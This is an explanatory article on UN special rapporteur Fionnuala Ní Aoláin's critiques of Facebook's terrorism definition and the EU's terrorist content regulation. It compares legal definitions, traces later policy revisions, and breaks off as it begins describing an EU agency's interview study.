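# Fionnuala Ní Aoláin on platform content moderation and definitions of terrorist content

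## Her UN office and the legal tests she applied

Fionnuala Ní Aoláin is an Irish professor of human rights law who holds chairs at the University of Minnesota and Queen's University Belfast. She served as the United Nations special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights from 1 August 2017 until November 2023. States re-elected her in 2020 for three more years, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Fionnuala Ní Aoláin*. The Sydney law professor Ben Saul succeeded her. Much of her research concerns what states do in the name of security. Her first book, *The Politics of Force* (2000), examined every conflict-related death that state agents caused in Northern Ireland, and she has since written widely on emergency powers. She joined the UN commission of inquiry on Syria in 2025 and Ireland's Council of State, which advises the president, in 2026.

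Part of Ní Aoláin's UN work concerned content moderation, meaning platforms' decisions to remove, restrict or keep what users post. In 2018 she told Facebook that its definition of terrorism was too broad, and with other UN experts she objected three times to the European Union's law on terrorist content online. She based her arguments on a legal test that human rights lawyers apply to any limit on speech, but her office had no power to enforce it.

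### What a special rapporteur can do

A special rapporteur is an independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council, a body of elected member states, appoints to report on one subject. The Council's predecessor created the counter-terrorism post in 2005, amid concern that measures adopted after the 11 September 2001 attacks were eroding basic rights. Rapporteurs are unpaid, apart from travel expenses and a daily allowance. They serve in a personal capacity, not as UN staff, according to HumanitarianWeb's *Call for applications for 16 independent mandate holder positions*.

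The experts report to the Council every year, and most also report to the UN General Assembly. They can visit a country only if its government agrees. By the end of 2024, 19 states had never received a visit from any of the Council's experts, and 16 of those had received requests but not accepted them, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Activities of special rapporteurs, independent experts and working groups* (2025). UN budget cuts have also reduced each expert's visits from two a year to one, as the International Service for Human Rights, a Geneva organisation, notes in *Human Rights Council members among least cooperative with UN experts*.

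Ní Aoláin could not make a country visit to Facebook or the EU, so she relied on communications, which are formal letters from one or more special rapporteurs to a government, company or international body. Some are urgent appeals about a violation in progress, and some set out allegations about past events. Others concern a bill, law or policy that the experts think is incompatible with human rights standards. She used this last type for both Facebook and the EU. The UN publishes letters about laws and policies after 48 hours and other communications after 60 days.

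The recipient of a communication has no legal duty to change anything, and the experts cannot compel it to answer. In 2024 they sent 665 communications to 124 states and 145 other recipients, and received 308 substantive replies to that year's letters, a little under half. The United States and Israel received the most letters in 2025 and, by ISHR's count, gave no substantive reply to any. European institutions can also fail to reply. When seven UN Special Rapporteurs (2021), with Ní Aoláin's mandate first among them, wrote to the heads of the European Commission and Parliament, they expressed regret that a 2020 letter on the terrorist content law had still received no response. A communication can therefore work only through argument and publicity, so much depends on the quality of its legal reasoning.

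### The three-part test

That reasoning starts from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that 170 states had ratified by 2018. Article 19 of the Covenant gives everyone the right to hold opinions without interference, and states may not limit that right at all. It also protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information of every kind, across borders and through any medium. States may limit this freedom if they meet the conditions that David Kaye (2018), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, set out while he held the parallel UN post on freedom of expression:

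- **Legality.** The limit must stand in a law that the state has adopted by its regular procedures and made public. The law must separate lawful from unlawful expression with "sufficient precision" and so restrict the discretion of officials.
- **Legitimate aim.** The limit must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. No other aim counts.
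- **Necessity and proportionality.** The limit must actually protect that aim, or be likely to, and must place the least possible burden on expression.

The state carries the burden of proof, and it must show necessity both when it passes the law and when it applies the law to a particular post.

Suppose a country enacts the rule "No one may publish material supporting extremism." The rule fails at the first step, legality, because people cannot tell from its wording what it prohibits. "Extremism" is not a specific act, and "supporting" could cover anything from sending money to expressing sympathy. A resident who shares a speech by a jailed separatist, a historian who uploads a recruitment poster from the 1970s, and a voter who writes that a banned party was right about housing cannot know whether they have broken the law. The official who enforces the rule has to decide what it means, and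 the next official may decide differently.

A limit must satisfy every condition, so a court could stop there. If it went on, the government could easily name a legitimate aim, because national security is on the list. But the government would then lose on necessity, because the rule covers the voter, whose post endangers nobody, and a ban on inciting violence would protect the public while restricting far less speech.

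Now suppose the country replaces the sentence with "No one may publish material that is intended to incite a killing and likely to bring one about." People can foresee what this forbids. The next question is whether deleting a given post is the least restrictive measure that works, and evidence can help answer it.

The test leaves some room for governments that might object that terrorism changes its methods and a law listing exact acts would soon be out of date. In their letter to the EU, the UN Special Rapporteurs asked for enough precision that people can regulate their own conduct and officials know what falls within the law. General words can meet that standard unless their meaning depends entirely on the person enforcing them. Kaye made the same complaint about laws against "extremism" that leave the term undefined.

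### Why companies fall outside it

The Covenant creates duties for the states that ratify it, which a company cannot do. If Facebook made the invented rule a condition of using its service, a user whose post it deleted would have no claim against Facebook under Article 19. States have a duty to ensure that private bodies do not interfere with free expression, but this means regulating platforms, and regulation can itself become a way to suppress speech.

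The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council adopted in 2011, fill part of the gap. Under them, a company should avoid causing or contributing to harm to people's rights, look for such harm in advance, consult the people its decisions affect, and provide a remedy when harm occurs. Where local law conflicts with international standards, the company should respect those standards as far as it can. The principles are not binding, but Kaye argued that the companies should follow them because of their "overwhelming role in public life globally". He found that few companies applied human rights standards at all, and that most of those that did applied them only to government demands, not to their own rules.

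Kaye also wanted companies to write the Article 19 conditions into their terms of service. He argued, in part, that this would serve their interests, because a company whose rules follow human rights law has a stronger basis for refusing a government's demand, and the government finds those rules harder to exploit.

The test in this proposal suits governments better than websites. A knitting forum may delete political posts, and a children's site may ban swearing, without citing national security. Kaye allowed companies to consider the size, structure and functions of their platforms when judging what is necessary and proportionate. That helps with the third condition but does little about the second, which permits only a closed list of aims. The legality condition is much easier to apply to companies, since any company can publish rules clear enough for users to predict what will get a post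 removed.

### No agreed definition of terrorism

International law has no precise, general definition of terrorism that a company could copy. States have tried and failed for almost a century to agree on one, as Tshepo Tlhacoane of the Amman Center for Human Rights Studies recounts (Tlhacoane (2026), in *Human Rights Council*). They have concluded 19 counter-terrorism instruments, but these do not cover every method and target. Meanwhile, the UN Security Council has required states to define terrorism in their own laws, so each state has written its own definition, often a vague one, and each platform has done the same.

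Much of the disagreement is about whom the definition might cover. Fuhrer (2026), in *HRC61ST*, summarised a Human Rights Council debate of March 2026 in which the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation insisted that any definition exclude the legitimate struggle of people under occupation. Algeria's representative recalled that others had once labelled the country's liberation movement terrorist.

A new definition from Saul prompted the debate. He set out to update the UN model definition, an earlier version of which Ní Aoláin had recommended to Facebook. Saul would limit terrorism to serious crimes in which someone intentionally causes death or serious bodily injury or takes hostages, so damage to property alone would not count. The offender must also aim to spread terror or unduly compel a government or international organisation, have a substantial political or ideological purpose, and intentionally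 cause serious damage to a country or international organisation. The definition excludes advocacy, protest and strikes that do not intentionally kill or seriously injure, as well as conduct in armed conflict that complies with the laws of war.

Delegations broadly agreed that the world needs a precise definition, but this did not amount to endorsing this one. Several campaign groups doubted that better wording would do enough, arguing that governments use counter-terrorism powers to avoid fair trials however the law defines the offence. They called for states to dismantle those powers. Their objection is stronger for governments that ignore their own statutes than for platforms, whose reviewers apply the written rule thousands of times, so changing the wording can change many outcomes.

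### How a post comes down

If a user posts a video of an armed group parading through a town, the platform may delete it for breaking the platform's own rules, usually worldwide. A national authority may also declare the video illegal and issue a removal order, a binding instruction to take it down. EU law gives the platform one hour to comply. Platforms generally carry out such legal demands only in the country that makes them.

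The authority may also send a referral, in which an official forwards the link and asks the company to check it against the company's own rules. The EU has had a dedicated Internet Referral Unit for some years, and Australia has similar arrangements. In 2021 the UN Special Rapporteurs criticised a proposal to widen the powers of the EU police agency Europol. The proposal described referrals as for the companies' "voluntary consideration". The company may refuse. If it agrees, it records the deletion as an application of its own rules, and the deletion generally takes effect worldwide.

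Referrals are useful because they can bring recruitment material to a company's attention faster than a court could act. They also let a state get a lawful post removed worldwide without passing a law, and so without having to show that the removal satisfies Article 19. The vaguer the company's rule, the more content a state can have removed this way. There is little evidence of how often this happens. Kaye cited a claim by Israel's justice minister that Facebook had granted nearly all of the government's requests to remove "incitement" between June and September 2016. He also cited reports that parties allied with governments in South-East Asia had used company rules against political criticism. Companies did not regularly publish figures on such requests, although Twitter had begun to.

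On each of these routes, a person or a program has to find the post and compare it with a rule. Users report posts, as do "trusted flaggers", who are given a special reporting channel by the company. The largest platforms also use software, including classifiers, which developers train on many posts that people have labelled as permitted or forbidden. A classifier scores each new post by how closely it resembles the forbidden ones, and the company decides what score sends a post to a human reviewer and what score, if any, triggers deletion. Other tools search for keywords or recognise copies of known files.

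Human reviewers then look at what software and users have flagged, often with only minutes for each decision. They pass hard cases to specialist teams at headquarters, where policy staff and lawyers decide. Their job is to judge context, such as whether the person who posted the parade video was recruiting for the group or reporting on it. When Kaye wrote, companies used automation mainly to flag posts for human review and only sometimes to remove them. Even with human review, companies made mistakes. Kaye listed removals of documentary accounts of conflict, evidence of war crimes and posts arguing against hate groups, and blamed short deadlines, too much reliance on automation and reviewers' weak grasp of local language and culture.

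### The setting in 2018

Kaye's report appeared in April 2018, when European governments were pressing platforms to remove more content faster. Germany had passed a law in 2017 threatening large platforms with heavy penalties for missing short deadlines to remove illegal content. In February 2018 the British government announced a tool for detecting terrorist material as it was uploaded, and in March the European Commission recommended active monitoring and filtering of illegal content. Kaye warned that companies under such pressure would delete lawful posts to protect themselves. He asked states to restrict content only by order of an independent court, and to stop requiring platforms to monitor what users upload.

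Kaye also judged the companies' rules to be, "like counter-terrorism legislation, excessively vague". Twitter banned threatening or promoting terrorism, YouTube banned content that promoted terrorist acts or incited violence, and Facebook banned supporting or praising the leaders of "dangerous organizations". A user could not have known from Facebook's wording whether a warm obituary of a guerrilla commander turned president was allowed. Kaye proposed that companies publish worked examples and build up a kind of case law, give users a real way to appeal, and support an independent council to hear complaints across the industry.

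His evidence was stronger on the wording of the rules than on their effects. He visited the headquarters of Facebook, Google, Twitter and others, but only one company answered his call for written submissions, compared with 21 states and 28 other organisations and individuals. Companies published almost nothing about removals under their own terms, so no one outside them could say how many lawful posts they had removed under their terrorism rules. The rules themselves were public, and later that year Ní Aoláin wrote to Facebook about the definition of terrorism in its rules.

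## The 2018 letter to Facebook on its definition of terrorism

Ní Aoláin wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, on 24 July 2018, and the letter became public on 3 September. She told him that Facebook's definition of terrorism was too broad and that its moderation policies seemed to lack a human rights approach. The fullest account of the letter is *U.N. Human Rights Experts Meet With Facebook on “Overly Broad” Definitions*, published by Just Security, a national security law website where Ní Aoláin was an executive editor. The article discloses her role there and largely endorses her case.

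Facebook had explained the definition in a blog post that April. Two of the company's policy chiefs wrote in the post that Facebook classified groups by their violence, not their political goals, and generally exempted governments, according to Osun Defender's *Facebook Urged To Narrow Its “Sweeping” Definition Of Terrorism*. Facebook said it had used the definition to delete 1.9 million pieces of ISIS and al-Qaeda content in the first quarter of 2018. Almost any definition of terrorism would cover those two groups, but Ní Aoláin was worried about the groups that Facebook's definition would cover and a narrower one would not.

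She also objected to how Facebook applied its rules. The company did not publish its criteria for sending cases to software, human moderators or both. It did not explain how it determined that a person belonged to a banned group, or whether the person or the group could contest the finding, and no independent body reviewed its decisions. If a student lost her account because her profile picture included a flag that some rebels also use, she could not tell whether a program had matched the flag or a reviewer had taken her for a member, so she would not know what to disprove. Facebook had recently introduced appeals, but only for some kinds of decision. Campaigners made a similar complaint in The Santa Clara Principles' *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg*. They wrote that Facebook rarely restored ordinary users' posts, while a Danish member of parliament and a museum had reached its staff after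 press coverage.

### The two definitions compared

Ní Aoláin asked Facebook to adopt the model definition that Martin Scheinin, an earlier holder of her post, set out in a 2010 report to the United Nations. Scheinin wrote it for legislatures and thought any wider definition would be a problem for human rights. To count as terrorism, an act must meet all three of his conditions, which concern the act itself, its purpose and its seriousness in law.

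| Element | Facebook's definition in 2018 | Model definition |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | An organisation or person outside government | Anyone |
| The act | Planned violence against people or property | Taking hostages, or violence that kills or seriously injures members of the general population or is meant to |
| Purpose | To intimidate civilians, a government or an international organisation | To spread terror among the public, or to compel a government or international organisation to act or not to act |
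| Motive | Political, religious or ideological | None required |
| Seriousness | No legal threshold | A serious crime in national law |

Facebook's definition covered a much wider range of acts but was narrower on motive. Scheinin did not think a definition of terrorism needed to include a motive, although he accepted that adding one could narrow it further.

Four invented cases bring out the differences:

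- **An ambush.** Rebels in a civil war ambush an army convoy and kill ten soldiers, hoping to force the president out. Facebook's definition covers them, because they planned violence to intimidate a government for a political aim. The model does not, at least on Just Security's reading, because soldiers in a convoy are not members of the general population.
- **A school siege.** Gunmen hold pupils hostage until the government frees some prisoners. Both definitions cover the gunmen if the prisoners are their political comrades. If the prisoners are their brothers, jailed for robbery, the gunmen have no political aim and only the model covers them.
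- **A pipeline.** Saboteurs blow up an empty pipeline at night to frighten a government into dropping an oil project, and they hurt nobody. Facebook's definition covers them because it includes violence against property. The model does not.
- **A state army.** Soldiers shoot villagers to terrorise a region into obedience. Facebook's definition exempts them because they work for a government. Nothing in the model's wording does.

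Under Facebook's terrorism rule alone, then, a user could praise the army but not the rebels who fought it.

The model is harder for a platform to use than this comparison suggests. It defines acts, whereas Facebook bans groups, and many armed groups attack both soldiers and civilians. If the rebels who ambushed the convoy also bombed a market last year, the platform has to decide whether one terrorist act makes the whole organisation terrorist. Scheinin addressed this problem in separate safeguards for official lists of terrorist groups. They require reasonable grounds to believe that the group knowingly took part in a terrorist act, prompt notice to the group, a right to court review, and expiry after twelve months unless the authority renews the listing. These safeguards address Ní Aoláin's complaint about weak means of challenge more directly than a definition could. Yet according to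 OHCHR's *UN human rights expert says Facebook’s ‘terrorism’ definition is too broad* (2018), the models she asked companies to adopt were those for terrorism and incitement.

Scheinin's model offence of incitement requires that the speaker intend a public message to incite a terrorist offence, and that the message create a real danger that someone will commit one. The message can qualify even if it calls for violence only in coded language. Scheinin also told states to avoid vague words such as "glorifying" and "promoting", but Facebook removed any praise or support for a banned group or its leaders. If a man writes "He was a hero to us" about a cousin who died fighting for such a group, Facebook's rule covers the post, while the model offence covers it only if he meant to provoke an attack and created a real danger of one.

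Scheinin, however, was describing a crime that can carry a prison sentence. Losing a post is a much smaller penalty, and a reviewer with a few minutes per decision can seldom establish what a stranger intended, so it is reasonable for a platform to act on less proof than a criminal court needs. Ní Aoláin left some room for this by accepting that companies could also remove other content that states may lawfully restrict, including incitement to hatred.

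### Rebels and the laws of war

Ní Aoláin's most specific legal objection concerned civil wars. International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, binds both the state and the organised groups fighting it. It prohibits attacks on civilians but not rebel attacks on soldiers. She wrote that Facebook's definition classified every non-state armed group in such a conflict as terrorist, even if the group obeyed these rules.

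A government can still try captured rebels for murder or treason, because fighters in a civil war do not have the immunity that soldiers have in a war between states. The objection to Facebook's definition therefore holds even if the ambush is a crime under domestic law, because it rests on keeping a distinction that protects civilians. If a group gets the same label for shooting soldiers as for shooting schoolchildren, it has one less reason to spare the children, though a Facebook label may carry little weight with a rebel commander. Governments also disagree about how counter-terrorism law and humanitarian law fit together, as NYU Law's *Defining Terrorism in International Law* explains. Many would call the ambush terrorism, so Facebook's definition was consistent with their practice even though it conflicted with humanitarian law.

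She also claimed more broadly that Facebook equated all non-state groups using violence "in pursuit of any goals or ends" with terrorists. Taken literally, this is wrong. Facebook's definition required an intent to intimidate and a political, religious or ideological aim, so it excluded a gang that robs banks for money. For rebel groups, the claim is close to the truth, because almost all of them have a political aim and it is hard to fight a government without trying to intimidate it. Just Security pointed out that George Washington's army would have met the definition. According to van Til's (2018) summary, *Facebook's 'terrorism' definition is too broad*, Ní Aoláin also wrote that only some violent acts by non-state actors amount to terrorism, which is easier to defend.

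### The evidence and Facebook's reply

The letter gave no examples of rebel groups that obey the laws of war, according to The Independent's *Facebook is helping governments shut down dissent with its definition of 'terrorism'*. Just Security supplied two cases from earlier press reports. In May 2017 the Guardian had reported on a Facebook manual that listed the Free Syrian Army, a Western-backed opposition force, among terrorist organisations and required moderators to remove its symbols and posts supporting it. That September the Daily Beast reported that Facebook had blocked posts and locked accounts of activists documenting the persecution of the Rohingya, a minority in Myanmar.

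The Syrian case supports her argument well, because the company applied the terrorist label to one side of a civil war. The Rohingya case is weaker evidence about the definition. Some activists received only a general notice about "community standards", and an Amnesty International researcher thought that opponents of the Rohingya had organised to report the posts. A narrower definition of terrorism would not have stopped the opponents from reporting posts. A better appeals process might have helped, so the case is more relevant to her complaints about procedure.

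Facebook spokeswoman Ruchika Budhraja said the company had published its definition to encourage this kind of dialogue. Facebook did not defend the wording. Executives met Ní Aoláin around the time the letter became public, and she called the discussion "very productive and open". It was to be the first of several meetings, in which Kaye also took part.

Kaye thought that the loose definition also made it harder for Facebook to resist governments that wanted a still broader one. Suppose a ministry asks Facebook to ban an opposition militia that attacks only army posts. Facebook would have no principled ground for refusing under the 2018 definition, because the militia already counts as terrorist. The model definition would let Facebook reply that the militia does not attack civilians, though a company with a large market to protect might give in anyway.

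### The revision of December 2018

Facebook revised the definition within months. Facebook's *Content Standards Forum* (2018), the minutes of a policy meeting on 11 December, credits criticism from academics, campaign groups and the UN for prompting the review. Staff had held six working groups and consulted 16 outside experts or organisations. They brought four drafts to the meeting:

- The first draft, which staff recommended, limited terrorism to attacks on civilians and others taking no active part in hostilities, or significant damage to property. Other armed groups would go into a new category.
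- The second continued to treat attacks on soldiers as terrorism.
- The third protected only "non-combatants", a term that staff found hard to define, and added economic aims.
- The fourth exempted armed groups that comply with humanitarian law.

The fourth draft came closest to Ní Aoláin's objection. One participant liked it in principle but thought it impractical, and staff feared being accused of making political judgements about who was a freedom fighter. There are good arguments for their choice. A company can more easily find out whether a group attacks civilians than whether it complies with the laws of war. To establish compliance, the company would have to investigate how the group chooses targets and treats prisoners, which can take a court years.

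The revision changed which armed groups Facebook called terrorist, but staff confirmed that it would not change enforcement. Facebook would still remove praise and support for the groups that lost the label, because its policy already banned groups involved in "organized violence", whatever their purpose. When someone at the meeting asked whether the revision was mainly about a politically loaded word and not about which posts stayed up, the answer was yes. Ní Aoláin had identified a real fault in the definition, but correcting it could not restore any posts while the wider ban remained. The participants approved the change on conditions that included another conversation with her.

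### Meta's policy in 2026

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, still uses a version of the recommended draft. Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* defines a terrorist as a non-state actor that engages in, advocates or substantially supports planned violence for a political, religious or ideological aim. The violence must involve causing or attempting to cause death or serious harm to civilians or others taking no direct part in hostilities, or causing significant property damage linked to such harm. The property damage requirement is narrower than in the 2018 draft, which counted significant damage on its own. Other parts are wider than the definition Ní Aoláin criticised. A group can now qualify by advocating violence without committing any, and the required intent is to "influence" a government rather than to intimidate it.

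The rebels who ambushed the convoy would no longer count as terrorists under this policy. If they repeatedly carried out such attacks but spared civilians, Meta could designate them as "Violent Non-State Actors", a category in the lower of its two tiers. A group that repeatedly sabotaged pipelines would fall into the same category. The hostage-takers with a political aim would still count as terrorists, and the state army would still fall outside the definition.

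The difference between the tiers is modest for users. Meta bans groups in both tiers from having accounts and removes posts that raise money for them or glorify their violence. For groups in the upper tier, it also removes other support, such as sharing a group's official statement without comment, and may remove references whose intent is unclear. A user could therefore repost the rebels' communiqué but could not call the ambush an achievement. The website of the magazine Criminal Legal News carries an undated set of rules, attributed to Facebook, that exempts violent non-state actors from the ban on praise. If the rules are authentic, users were once freer to praise such groups than they are now.

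Meta permits news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation in both tiers, but it expects users to make their intent clear and says it removes ambiguous posts by default. This reverses the burden of proof in the three-part test, under which a state must justify the restriction. A company need not follow a state's procedure, but under this default Meta may remove posts by people who write ironically or assume that their friends know the context.

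The list of banned groups remains secret. In 2021 The Intercept published a leaked snapshot that included hate groups, criminals, terrorists, militarised social movements and violent non-state actors. According to Gizmodo's *Facebook’s List of 4,000 Banned Entities Includes Hate Groups, Criminals* (2021), it had well over 4,000 entries and appeared to mirror the interests of the US government and military. The Intercept (2023) later obtained internal material in which Meta admitted that the policy had removed more speech than it intended. This admission is better evidence of overreach than anything outside critics had produced, but it does not show how many of the removed posts concerned rebels or political dissent.

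Ní Aoláin got part of what she wanted on independent review. Meta created the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against its moderation decisions. In an early case, 2020-005-FB-UA, the Board found that the policy's terms "praise" and "support" were unclear, a finding that comes up again in the Oversight Board's *Public Comment Appendix for 2021-006-IG-UA*. The later case concerned an Instagram post about the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdish armed group PKK. Facebook had removed the post after mislaying its own guidance allowing such discussion. The present policy expressly permits discussion of designated people's human rights and defines "glorification" and "support" with examples. But the Board can hear only a tiny share of disputes, and users still cannot look up whether a group is designated.

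### Whether US law ties Meta's hands

Meta's upper tier includes every group that the US government designates as a foreign terrorist organisation or global terrorist. Since January 2024 Meta has had a procedure for delisting groups that give up violence, but groups on those US lists are not eligible, according to its *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*. Meta would still be bound by these lists if it adopted Scheinin's definition.

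Facebook has reason to be cautious because American law makes it a crime to knowingly provide a designated foreign terrorist organisation with material support. That includes services, and an account could count as one. The law is a much weaker reason for deleting other people's posts, such as praise for a listed group that someone writes on their own initiative. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court upheld the ban for training and advice given in coordination with such groups, but distinguished this from independent advocacy.

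The law also cannot explain how Meta treats groups that only Meta has designated. The company says it keeps the list secret because of security and legal risks and to stop groups from evading enforcement. Evasion is a plausible worry for a small network that does not know Meta has noticed it, but it is a poor reason to withhold names that the US government already publishes.

Relying on US lists also makes the policy a weaker defence against governments, which was Kaye's concern. Meta describes its designation process as neutral between regions and ideologies, but other governments can reply that Meta accepts the US lists in full and ask why their own lists should count for less.

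### Saul's revision of the model

Ben Saul, Ní Aoláin's successor, published his update of the model definition in January 2026. The Amman Center for Human Rights Studies' *Defining Terrorism to Respect and Protect Human Rights* (2026) recounts his argument that overbroad definitions do damage well beyond criminal trials, because states also base police and intelligence powers, financial sanctions and immigration measures on them. He also found that vague definitions breach article 15 of the Covenant, which requires criminal offences to be clear.

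Saul's definition exempts lawful conduct in armed conflict, so the ambush would fall outside it if the rebels had followed humanitarian law. Scheinin left this point to interpretation. Saul's definition does not count mental harm. Unlike Scheinin's model, it requires a purpose, but it leaves out religious motives because, according to Fuhrer, Saul thinks naming them stigmatises believers. Meta's definition is closer to Saul's than Facebook's was to Scheinin's, since it has a narrower property clause and focuses on people outside the fighting. However, it still names religious aims and exempts states. In reply to Ukraine about Russian attacks, Saul told the Human Rights Council that deliberate attacks on civilian infrastructure to spread terror are war crimes and could in some conditions be terrorism too.

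The Cairo Institute for Human Rights Studies (2026) welcomed the new text because it would exclude much of the conduct that states now prosecute as terrorism. It also told the Council about five people whom Arab governments had extradited between 2022 and 2025 through a regional council of interior ministers. All five have since disappeared in custody or face torture. The institute asked the Council to make states adopt the definition and to end detention without due process.

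## The European Union's regulation on terrorist content online

On 12 September 2018, nine days after Ní Aoláin's letter to Facebook became public, the European Commission proposed a law on terrorist content online. EU states could already order companies to remove such content, but typically did so only during criminal proceedings involving a judge or prosecutor, according to *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The Commission wanted a faster procedure that did not depend on a prosecution. Because the Covenant binds every EU state, Ní Aoláin could apply the three-part test directly to this proposal, which she could not do with Facebook.

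### The proposal and the case for it

The draft applied to hosting service providers, companies that store users' material and make it available to others. A national authority could order a provider to remove terrorist content within one hour. The definition of terrorist content included glorification, or praise of terrorist acts. The draft also set rules for referrals, the non-binding notices that authorities already sent to companies. A provider that received a removal order would have to take "proactive measures" against terrorist content, such as automated filtering, and report on them. The Canary's *The UN airs serious concerns about an EU bid to control terrorist* (2018) put the highest penalty at 4% of a company's global revenue.

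The EU first tried voluntary cooperation through the EU Internet Forum, which it launched in December 2015 to bring officials and technology companies together. Francese Coutinho (2019) explains in *European Commission* that the Commission hoped a law would overcome the forum's limitations. The European Commission (2018) argued that terrorist content remained easy to find after a series of attacks in the EU. National leaders had asked in June 2017 for better automatic detection, with legislation if necessary, and some countries had begun to pass their own laws. A single EU law would spare companies from following a different one in each country.

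There was also a good argument for removing content quickly. In March 2019 a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, streamed his attack on social media, and it has since inspired other attackers. Officials, company staff and campaigners who spoke to FRA all accepted that companies need to remove such footage quickly, but some doubted that everything the law covers is equally urgent.

Other critics wanted a stricter law. The Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns against extremist groups, thought the proposal left companies too much leeway. Later experience partly supports that concern. Many companies based outside the EU have not appointed the legal representative that the law requires, and FRA found that they are less likely to respond to orders.

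### Three letters to the EU

Ní Aoláin, Kaye and Joseph Cannataci, the special rapporteur on privacy, sent their first letter on 7 December 2018, and it became public on 11 December under the reference OL OTH 71/2018. *Terrorist Content Regulation* (2018), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, summarises their objections. They thought the definition set no precise threshold for glorification and ignored intent, so it could cover the work of journalists and human rights organisations. They expressed "exceptional concern" about the one-hour limit, which left a company no time to assess an order properly.

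They also objected that the authorities issuing orders did not have to be independent, so bodies with no experience of protecting human rights could issue them. They saw referrals as a way for those authorities to avoid human rights law altogether. They warned that the proactive measures would amount to a duty to monitor everything users upload, with filters blocking some material before anyone could see it.

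The second letter, OL OTH 73/2020, went unanswered. In the third, OL OTH 229/2021, the UN Special Rapporteurs recalled that the second had identified significant gaps in the draft's precision, clarity and legal certainty.

Seven rapporteurs signed that third letter on 21 October 2021. They wrote mainly about the EU's counter-terrorism agenda of December 2020 and its plans for Europol, but they repeated that the regulation's definition was too broad and that courts had too little oversight of removals. They added that the agenda used the term "extremist material" without defining it. Under the Europol plans, the agency would exchange personal data, including users' IP addresses, with companies in connection with "terrorist content", a term the plans did not define.

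The EU had already adopted the regulation by then, in April 2021, but the rapporteurs cited the Commission's 2018 draft and wrote that the agenda was still proposing adoption. Their third letter is therefore a poor guide to the final law, which has a different definition of terrorist content from the draft.

### The objections against the adopted text

The regulation has applied since 7 June 2022. In *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed*, Albus describes it as the first EU instrument to bind hosting companies to rules on moderating illegal content. The table compares it with the objections raised in 2018.

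| Objection in 2018 | Adopted provision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Glorification is too vague | Article 2(7) | Partly met |
| The definition ignores intent | Article 2(7) | Partly met |
| Journalists and human rights groups could lose posts | Article 1(3) | Mostly met |
| One hour is too short | Article 3 | Rejected |
| Authorities need not be independent | Articles 4, 9 and 12 | Partly met |
| Referrals bypass the law | Recital 40 | Rejected |
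| Companies would have to filter uploads | Article 5 | Mostly met |

Article 2(7) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) defines terrorist content by reference to the offences in Directive 2017/541, the EU's main criminal law on terrorism. The definition covers, among other things, material that incites, solicits or threatens such an offence. Glorification can count as indirect incitement, but only if it creates a danger that someone will commit an offence. This is much narrower than Facebook's ban on praise. Scheinin's model offence also requires intent, as does the directive when a state prosecutes someone for provoking terrorism. The regulation lists wording, context and potential for harm among the factors officials should consider, but it does not list intent.

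The man who wrote "He was a hero to us" about his dead cousin should be able to keep his post under this definition, because he doesn't urge anyone to act. If he added "and you should finish what he started", an official could reasonably order the post removed. If he wrote "may our sons be like him", officials in two countries could reach different decisions.

Under Article 1(3), material that someone shares for education, journalism, art, research or countering terrorism is not terrorist content. The article also protects controversial opinions in public debate. Human rights work is not on the list, so an activist who posts a video of an execution as evidence of a war crime would have to show that the post was for journalism, research or another listed purpose.

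The EU kept the one-hour deadline but softened it slightly. Except in emergencies, an authority must explain the procedure to a company at least 12 hours before sending it a first order. A company can delay if it cannot comply for technical reasons or if the order contains manifest errors, but not because it thinks the content is lawful. A company that systematically breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 4% of its turnover, according to the Council of the EU's *Terrorist content online*.

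Under the three-part test, governments have to show that such a short deadline is necessary. Campaigners wrote in a letter published by Homo Digitalis (2019) that there was no evidence that it was. Some officials have since told FRA that they accept delays of up to 24 hours, which supports the campaigners' argument. A much shorter deadline may still be necessary for a live-streamed attack, but these officials evidently do not think it is necessary for every post.

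Article 12 lets each member state decide who issues removal orders. These authorities may not take instructions from other bodies in this work, but they can be police forces or intelligence services. In Ireland, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Terrorist Content Online Regulation*, the police issue the orders and the media regulator supervises companies exposed to terrorist content. Only a few countries involve a court.

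Under Article 4, an authority in the country where the company has its EU base can cancel a removal order from another state if the order seriously or manifestly violates the regulation or fundamental rights. Article 9 lets companies and users go to court. Both remedies come after the removal, so they do little for someone whose post was about a recent event, such as a protest the day before.

The EU dropped the rules on referrals from the regulation's articles, but recital 40 confirms that authorities may continue to send them. The rapporteurs, Index on Censorship (2018) and other groups had objected that companies would check referred content against their own terms and not against the law. That remains true, and none of the regulation's safeguards apply to referrals. The regulation does not require authorities to give reasons for a referral or count it in their annual reports.

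Referrals still greatly outnumber removal orders. Several officials told FRA that companies now respond to referrals more readily because a binding order could follow. Although the regulation does not govern referrals, it has therefore probably strengthened a practice that Ní Aoláin and her colleagues wanted to restrain.

Article 5 replaced proactive measures with "specific measures", which a company must take only if an authority finds that it is exposed to terrorist content. Two removal orders within 12 months can be enough for such a finding. The company chooses its own measures but must provide human oversight if it automates them. Authorities may not require it to use automated tools or monitor all content.

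Statewatch's *EU* describes a letter in which more than 60 organisations argued that the text would still encourage companies to use filters. Their prediction is plausible, because a company with millions of uploads a day has few other ways to find terrorist content before the authorities do.

Ní Aoláin and her colleagues were not solely responsible for these changes. The Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, had aligned the definition more closely with the criminal directive in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018). Ministers agreed that version on 6 December, one day before the rapporteurs sent their letter. NGOs had asked for significant changes on 4 December, in CDT's *Letter to Ministers of Justice and Home Affairs on the Proposed Regulation* (2018). The European Parliament asked FRA for a legal opinion in February 2019. When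 Human Rights Watch (2021) and other groups urged the Parliament to reject the final text, they credited the improvements to the Parliament's negotiators, the long debate and civil society.

### What officials and companies told FRA

FRA's study is the best evidence so far of how the law works. Between July 2024 and January 2025, its staff interviewed 62 people from national authorities, hosting companies, civil society and universities. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes.

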